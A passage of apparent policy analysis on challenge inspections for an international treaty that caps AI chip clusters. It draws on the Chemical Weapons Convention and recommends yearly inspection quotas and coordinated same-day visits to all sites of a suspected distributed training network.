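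The treaty should not let a suspected government veto an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and its Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. An AI council with two members would need a simpler rule that lets either member order an inspection alone.

A legal right to demand inspections may not be enough, because governments may be reluctant to use it. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection, although several accused others of cheating. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, may reveal how it got its information, and invites a demand in return. A chip treaty could make these inspections more routine by giving each side a yearly number to use without stating its reasons. Finding nothing would then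 be less politically damaging, and informants would be easier to protect.

The inspectors would need less access than they do at a declared site. They would first check whether the building contained more AI chips than the treaty allows, which they could do without reading any files. At a military base, the host could cover other equipment while the inspectors counted the chips. If they found a cluster, they would need the chips' serial numbers to trace who bought them, and the network records to see which other sites the cluster had connected to.

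Rahman expects that a single site could lead inspectors to the rest of a network, but he warns against visiting the sites one at a time. Training runs that use the newer methods can continue after losing some of their machines, and news of the first visit would reach the other operators within minutes. He recommends coordinated visits to all the suspected sites. In his 34-site example, 34 teams would each make a visit on the same day, for a total nearly twice what New START allowed in a year. A treaty capping cluster size should therefore count a coordinated operation against one suspected network as a single challenge under its quota.
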